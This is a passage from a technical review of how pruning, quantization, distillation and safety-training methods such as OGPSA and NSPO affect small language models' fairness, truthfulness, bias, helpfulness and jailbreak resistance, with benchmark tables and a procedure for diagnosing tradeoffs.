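| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 41.5% | 67.1% | 28.3% | 55.2% | 64.1% |
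| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 36.0% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2:4 pruning (Wanda) | 59.6% | 42.2% | 47.3% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 49.7% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.9% at 4 bits, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% at full precision. The larger model's weights would take up about 0.75 gigabytes if all of them used 4 bits, and the smaller model's take up about one gigabyte at 16 bits. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some layers at higher precision. For a similar amount of memory, the model with more weights at lower precision scored higher.

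Lin and colleagues conclude that compressing a larger model works better than training a small one from scratch. But Qwen2.5-1.5B is itself a small pre-trained model, and quantization lowered its score by about a point. The advantage was already there before compression, so the comparison mainly shows that the 1.5-billion-parameter model is better than the 0.5-billion-parameter one.

Fairness scores also distort the overall ranking. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost ten points below the 1.5-billion-parameter model overall, entirely because its fairness score was 28.3%, compared with 71.8% for the smaller model. Without fairness, the average rises steadily with size.

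The pruned Llama model is a more extreme case. Its ethics score fell from 81.3% to 59.6% and its robustness score fell by 24 points, but its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%. The gain in fairness limited the drop in the overall score to four points, even though the other three scores fell by almost 18 points on average.

The pruned model may not have become fairer, even though this looks like a value tradeoff. In one type of fairness question, the model is told to state a preference between social groups. When von Rad and colleagues applied the same kind of pruning to Llama-3.1-8B, its score on these questions rose from 0 to 44%. They think the pruned model was simply worse at following the instruction to choose. Its total fairness score fell slightly in their study, so the doubling that Lin and colleagues found may also depend on which fairness tests they included and how they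 calibrated the pruning.

They also distilled the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into the 3-billion-parameter one, using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The student improved on all four qualities, and its overall score rose from 54.9% to 56.5%. But the experiment had no control model trained on Alpaca without a teacher, so the extra training alone could have produced the gain. The student also scored higher than its teacher on robustness and fairness, which imitation alone does not easily explain.

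### Can pruning preserve truthfulness?

Pruning individual weights leaves width unchanged, so it can show whether a model needs those weights to compute a quality, even when the hidden state has room to represent it. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements on six topics, such as which country a city is in. They trained probes on one layer's hidden states to tell the true statements from the false ones, then tested the probes on a topic left out of training.

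Each pruned model lost half of its weights, but the cuts were divided differently between layers. The table includes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and results for two kinds of probe. The second, called TTPD, gave much more consistent results across repeated runs.

| How the cuts were divided | Perplexity | Accuracy, logistic probe | Accuracy, TTPD probe |
|---|---|---|---|
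| No pruning | 8.3 | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Equally between layers (Wanda) | 12.0 | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Fewer where true and false are easiest to separate (SWL) | 12.1 | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| Fewer where more weights have unusually high importance (OWL) | 12.2 | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| OWL's pattern in early layers, SWL's in later ones (TPLO) | 11.9 | 80.8% | 87.9% |

Pruning equally made truth harder for a probe to read, even though the number of dimensions stayed the same. The pruned model also predicted text much less well, so the loss may reflect general damage. A probe for an unrelated property, such as a statement's topic, would have helped show whether the damage was specific to truth.

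Protecting the middle layers, where true and false statements were easiest to separate, did not help. Fu and colleagues suggest that this removed important weights elsewhere. The middle layers depend on what the early layers compute, so the method they propose, TPLO, keeps more of the early layers. It recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy with the logistic probe and almost a third with TTPD.

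Pruning different weights at the same sparsity can therefore preserve some of the information about truth, so a lack of parameters did not cause all of the original loss. The choice of weights may not need to target truth, since OWL, which was designed for general performance, did about as well as TPLO with the more consistent probe. Adding truthfulness questions to the calibration data raised TPLO to 88.7% but did not consistently help the other methods.

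These probes measure whether a model represents a statement as true, but they don't measure whether its answers will match that representation. The added calibration questions only slightly improved results on TruthfulQA, which tests a model's answers.

### Does pruning create bias?

The worry that compression damages rare cases first predates today's language models. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites work by Hooker and colleagues from 2019 and 2020, which found that pruning image classifiers disproportionately harmed performance on unusual images and underrepresented groups, a loss that an average score can hide.

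Rath and Maliakkal looked for a similar effect in three language models. They used 12,148 questions that do not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something. The three options are a stereotyped answer, a non-stereotyped answer, and the correct one, which is that the answer is unknown. A model that guesses at random would choose the stereotype a third of the time.

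| Model | Stereotyped answers, original | Half the weights removed (Wanda) | 70% removed (Wanda) | Rise in perplexity with half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% |

At 50% sparsity, Mistral's ability to predict text hardly changed, but it chose stereotyped answers far more often than chance. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this. The other two models became no more biased at that sparsity, and one of them was the smallest in the study, so the number of remaining weights does not predict the bias by itself.

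At 70%, between 47% and 59% of the questions that had never received a stereotyped answer received at least one. Rath and Maliakkal interpret this as new bias, but guessing could explain much of it. They asked each question five times, and five independent random guesses would include at least one stereotyped answer 87% of the time. Gemma chose each of the three options about a third of the time. It could no longer recognise that a question had no answer, but it did not favour stereotypes.

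The study also concludes that Wanda is especially dangerous because it preserves fluent language while removing safe behaviour. It proposes a plausible mechanism, which is that Wanda scores weights on ordinary web text. Such text seldom requires a model to withhold judgement, so the weights for that behaviour may look unimportant. The effect of calibration data on mathematics supports the general idea, but Rath and Maliakkal did not test whether it applies to bias. Adding unanswerable questions to the calibration data could test this.

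The two pruning methods also gave mixed results. Removing half of Mistral's weights with Wanda led to more stereotyped answers than deleting the smallest weights (52% against 41%). In Phi-3.5, deleting the smallest weights raised the rate to about a third, while Wanda left it almost unchanged. In both models, bias depended strongly on which weights were removed, even though the number removed was the same.

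Quantization can change individual answers too. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while the average bias scores changed by less than 2% because changes in both directions cancelled out.

### Can a teacher be too strong?

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a "capacity gap", in which a larger teacher sometimes produces a worse student than a smaller one does. It cites earlier work in which the best teacher size grew roughly in proportion to the student's size. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a very strong teacher's reasoning may be too subtle for a small student to learn, and describes methods that start with an easier teacher and move to stronger ones.

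A student can also become more like its teacher without getting better at the task, a possibility that *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses. Distillation commonly minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

divergence = sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each option and *q* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 50% and two wrong answers 30% and 20%. A student starts with 40%, 10% and 50%, and training changes this to 40%, 45% and 15%. The divergence falls from 0.26 to 0.05, but the student's favourite answer is still wrong. For the same reason, a student can match its teacher on most text and still differ on a quality that matters in few places, such as refusal or the expression of confidence.

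The name "capacity gap" is misleading, because the gap can have causes other than the student's capacity. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters learned mathematics from written reasoning. It added a comparison with each student's performance before distillation, and found that most of the students had become worse. Distillation did not change their number of parameters, so their size cannot explain the decline. The decline was smaller when training made fewer updates, which suggests that forgetting may be part of the cause.

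Training a model to write shorter reasoning can also improve one quality and worsen another, even though its parameter count stays the same. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method, L1, lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal of harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8% but raised the share of unanswerable questions it recognised from 75.8% to 79.0%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 hardly affected refusal but lowered recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. A version of DPO designed to preserve safety shortened the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model while slightly improving both qualities. Small models may be more fragile in some respects, but the training method also determined which quality suffered.

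Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for the capacity gap on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were far better than the students. If the gap came from limited capacity, the weaker teacher should help the smallest students more than the stronger teacher does, and this advantage should shrink as the students grow. When the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, this pattern appeared in eight of the eleven tasks on which distillation helped. When the teachers were the same size but one wrote longer reasoning, it appeared in only two of ten.

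Even the eight tasks are weak evidence, because most results came from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task. When the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, they found no capacity gap that held across the seeds. On tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's at every size. Much of this advantage came from the stronger teacher supplying more correct solutions, and it largely disappeared when both teachers provided the same amount of data.

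## How can a developer of a small model find and remove a tradeoff?

A developer can trace a tradeoff to its cause with a few controlled training runs, and can often reduce it without enlarging the model. This matters because memory and speed limits often rule out a larger model.

### Where small models run

Many small models run on phones. Apple announced its third generation of foundation models in June 2026, including AFM 3 Core, an on-device model with 3 billion parameters. Google's smallest Gemma 4 models are E2B and E4B. Their model card on Hugging Face lists 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters, or 5.1 and 8 billion with embeddings. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page says that both can work offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi and Jetson Nano, two small computers common in embedded devices. Gemma 4 is also the basis of Gemini Nano 4, the newest version of Gemini Nano. According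 to the Android Developers Blog (2026), Gemini Nano was already available on over 140 million devices.

Some on-device models are much smaller. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) compares a model of about 300 million parameters with seven others of 270 to 600 million. Size also affects the cost of online services. Google notes in its documentation that models with more parameters and higher precision need more processing, memory and power. A company that sorts millions of messages a day may therefore prefer a small model.

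Memory is the tightest limit on a phone. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on mobile models, estimates that an app can reliably use only about 2 gigabytes of memory on a phone with 8. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 4 billion parameters would fill those 2 gigabytes and leave no memory for the conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar limit of roughly 4 billion parameters for flagship phones. Users also have to download the model, and fewer will do so if the file is large.

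A larger model is also slower. *metalSPARSE* (Awasthi and Awasthi, 2026) explains that a language model reads every weight from memory for each token it writes. If a phone's memory delivered 60 gigabytes per second, a model with 2 gigabytes of weights could write at most 30 tokens per second, and one with 4 gigabytes at most 15. According to Android Developers' *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, E2B runs three times as fast as E4B.

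Getting around these limits often requires an expensive phone. Apple's larger on-device model keeps 20 billion parameters in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory, which most iPhones lack, according to TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026). Keverenge counted only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4 in August (*Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, 2026). Researchers have also streamed a 177-billion-parameter model from a phone's storage (*Millie 2*, 2026), and extreme quantization can shrink a 27-billion-parameter model to 3.9 gigabytes (PrismML, *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, 2026).

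### A testing procedure

Suppose a developer trains a small model to be helpful, then trains it to be harmless, and finds that it has become less helpful. The following runs can narrow down the cause:

1. Train the original model for each goal alone. The scores estimate the ceiling for each goal at that size.
2. Train it for both goals, once in the planned order and once with the two sets of examples mixed together.
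3. Repeat the single-goal and mixed runs on a wider model, with the same data and reward.
4. Return to the original width, then change the reward or the data.
5. Repeat every run with several random seeds.

The tests must stay the same throughout. They should include innocent requests that sound dangerous and prompts that call for both qualities. The grading must give full credit to an answer that has both qualities, or the test itself will create a conflict between them.

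The third step is the hardest, because few developers can afford to pretrain a wider model, and the next size in the same family usually differs in more than width. Raising an adapter's rank does not substitute for a wider model, because the hidden state keeps its original width. Each width also needs its own learning rate.

The number of seeds matters because the differences between versions may be small. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, and the developer runs three seeds of each version. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way, so a three-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

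The next table contains invented scores for three models with different problems. Each pair gives helpfulness, then harmlessness.

| Training run | Capacity conflict | Objective conflict | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal alone | 80, 90 | 80, 90 | 80, 90 |
| Helpfulness first, then harmlessness | 62, 90 | 62, 90 | 62, 90 |
| Both goals mixed | 71, 82 | 71, 81 | 79, 89 |
| Each goal alone, double width | 82, 91 | 82, 91 | 82, 91 |
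| Both goals mixed, double width | 81, 90 | 72, 81 | 81, 90 |
| Both goals mixed, original width, new reward | 71, 83 | 79, 89 | 79, 89 |

The planned order gives 62 and 90 in all three cases, so the developer cannot identify the cause from that run alone.

In the forgetting column, mixing the examples brings both scores within a point of their ceilings at the original width. The model had enough capacity for both goals, but the harmlessness training erased some of its helpfulness.

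Mixing leaves a large shortfall in the other two columns. With a capacity conflict, the shortfall is nine points for helpfulness and eight for harmlessness at the original width, but one point for each at double width. With an objective conflict, the shortfall is nine points for each at the original width and ten for each at double width. A new reward that gives full credit for a safe and useful answer then removes nearly all of this shortfall.

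Real results will be less tidy, because one model can have several problems at once. If neither a wider model nor a new reward helps, the developer should check for missing examples, poor training settings and quirks in the grading.

### Protecting other abilities during safety training

If safety training makes a model forget other abilities, a developer can restrict the training to changes that hardly affect them. Two recent methods do this by projection, removing the part of an update that points in a protected direction.

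*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduces orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It works with gradients, which give the direction in weight space in which a loss rises fastest. The main experiments protected helpfulness and truthfulness, using 200 examples of each. Training repeats these steps:

1. Every few updates, compute one gradient on the helpfulness examples and another on the truthfulness examples.
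2. Turn these into directions at right angles to each other, *u*₁ and *u*₂, dropping one if they are nearly the same.
3. Compute the safety gradient *g*.
4. Subtract its components along the protected directions: *g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*g* · *u*₂)*u*₂.
5. Update the weights using *g*′.

For example, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). The update is 20% shorter, but a small step no longer changes the protected loss. This applies Young's geometry to the weights instead of the hidden state.

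The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on refusals followed by DPO. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary safety training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
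| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| Robustness to altered inputs (AdvGLUE) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |

OGPSA recovered 97% of the loss on IFEval and 89% of the loss on SimpleQA, but neither score exceeded the original model's. General knowledge scores fell further than with ordinary training, and science and robustness scores recovered only partly.

The method also worked on much smaller models. Fine-tuning alone, with OGPSA, raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's resistance to jailbreaks from 38.4 to 85.4. Its IFEval score was 23.8, compared with 22.6 originally and 17.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its SimpleQA and MMLU scores also finished slightly above their original values. The 3-billion-parameter model finished slightly below its original scores on all three tests, so larger models did not always lose less.

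The protected directions may represent something broader than the chosen examples. When the researchers replaced the reference data with 200 school mathematics problems, the model scored 3.44% on SimpleQA after fine-tuning, compared with 0.79% without protection. Mathematics problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so using them may have protected a general tendency to answer questions, which training on refusals would otherwise weaken.

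OGPSA protects an ability only for small steps, and the relevant directions change during training. In the DPO experiments, the SimpleQA score was 3.35% when the researchers recomputed the directions every five updates and 1.50% when they never recomputed them. The gradients also come from average losses, so an update could improve some protected answers and damage others without changing the average.

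Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, protect individual inputs instead. Their method, NSPO, uses the fact that each weight matrix *W* multiplies the vectors that reach it. Let *K* be a table whose columns are the vectors that reach *W* when the model works on general tasks. If a change Δ to the weights satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

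(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*

so the matrix gives the same outputs on those tasks as before. NSPO finds such changes as follows:

1. Run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, and record *K* for each weight matrix.
2. Calculate the eigenvectors of *KK*ᵀ and keep those with eigenvalues close to zero. These are the directions that the general tasks hardly use.
3. During reinforcement learning for safety, project each gradient onto these directions.
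4. Update the weights with the projected gradient.

Suppose a matrix receives two numbers, and general tasks use only the first. Safety training can then change the weights on the second number without affecting those tasks. If the general tasks use both numbers in varying combinations, any change to the weights will affect them. A wider layer receives more numbers and may have more unused directions, so this kind of spare capacity depends on width.

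On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench. None of the seven ability scores fell by more than 0.1 points. Llama3-8B also became safer, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%, and its scores on two difficult question sets fell by about 0.7 points.

Niu and colleagues built NSPO on GRPO and compared the two. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO improved safety but damaged other abilities. With the penalty, it preserved those abilities but improved safety much less. NSPO came close to the better GRPO result on both safety and other abilities, using models of the same size.

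### How much spare room do these results imply?

A lack of parameters did not, by the existence test, cause most of the ability loss these methods prevented. Even the half-billion-parameter Qwen model could become much harder to jailbreak without getting worse at following instructions. OGPSA protected only two directions among billions of weights, which suggests much of the damage came from a small part of each update.

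When Niu and colleagues increased the number of examples that NSPO protects from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe. They attribute this to the larger sample leaving fewer unused directions. This hints at a limit, but NSPO can run out of directions before the model runs out of capacity, because a model can change its internal outputs and still give good answers.

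The safety tests in both papers mainly reward refusal or the absence of harmful content. Neither paper's main tests check whether the models also become more likely to refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether a model keeps its knowledge and skills than about whether it can be both helpful and harmless on the same prompt.

### Choosing a remedy

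The table matches each test result with possible remedies and their main costs.

| What improves the result | Likely cause | Remedies | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider model | Capacity conflict | A larger model, separate adapters, retrieval, or passing hard cases to another model | More memory, storage, delay or server use |
| A reward that accepts answers serving both goals | Objective conflict | Change the reward | New ratings or graders, and a risk that the model exploits the new reward |
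| Mixing the two sets of examples | Forgetting | Mixed training, OGPSA, NSPO or weight averaging | Longer training, or some loss of safety |
| New or corrected examples | Poor data | Better data | Time to collect, write and check examples |
| Different training settings | Poor optimization | Tune the settings | More training runs |
| Different grading or generation settings | Benchmark artefact | Repair the test | Earlier scores are no longer comparable |

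When the reward is at fault, changing it can work without a larger model, as the calibration experiments showed.

Mixed training is simple, but it can weaken the new behaviour. In the OGPSA experiments, adding 10,000 general examples to both stages of the Qwen model's safety training kept the SimpleQA score at 3.49% but reduced resistance to jailbreaks from 95.5 to 73.2. Mixing also raised the fine-tuning time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes, while OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes. NSPO took about 8% longer per step than GRPO without the penalty, but it was faster than standard GRPO. On Qwen, it also used about 3 gigabytes more graphics memory than either version of GRPO.

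Separate adapters can help when several tasks compete for one shared adapter. Khan proves that each private adapter adds its own capacity to the limit on total information about the labels. For example, if two independent yes-or-no tasks share a one-bit adapter, adding a private one-bit adapter raises the limit from one bit to two. But separate adapters lose some of the benefit of sharing, so in Khan's analysis, dividing tasks into groups helps only if it reduces interference by more than the redundancy it loses between groups.

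A developer can decide which tasks to group by comparing their gradients at the start of training. Khan shows that, in a simplified model with normally distributed data, the cosine between two tasks' gradients has the same sign as the correlation between their labels, provided the calculation corrects for correlations in the input. This check takes little compute, but real tasks may not follow the simplified model.

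Each extra adapter takes up storage, and the system must choose one before it answers. Separate adapters are practical for distinct features such as photo editing, for which Apple uses specialised adapters in its server-based image model. They are a poor solution for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a single prompt can require both.

Retrieval suits a model that lacks facts. The system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the model does not have to store every fact in its weights. The longer prompt delays the start of the answer. Google's *Gemma 4* developer page gives a reading speed of 557 tokens per second for E2B on the main processor of a Galaxy S26 Ultra, so 1,000 extra tokens would add about 1.8 seconds. The developer also has to store and update the documents, and a small model may still make claims that the documents do not support.

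The remaining option is to use the small model for ordinary requests and send hard ones to a larger model. Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning* describes a feature that lets an app switch models within a session, including between on-device and cloud models.

Suppose 20% of requests are hard. The small model answers 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly, while the large model answers 97% and 90% correctly. If the system sends 80% of the hard requests and, by mistake, 10% of the easy ones to the large model, overall accuracy rises from 88% to about 93%. The large model handles 24% of all requests.

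Those requests cost money, take extra time, send user data off the device and don't work offline. The calculation also assumes that the system can recognise most hard requests. If the system relies on the small model's stated confidence, an overconfident model will answer many questions that it should pass on.
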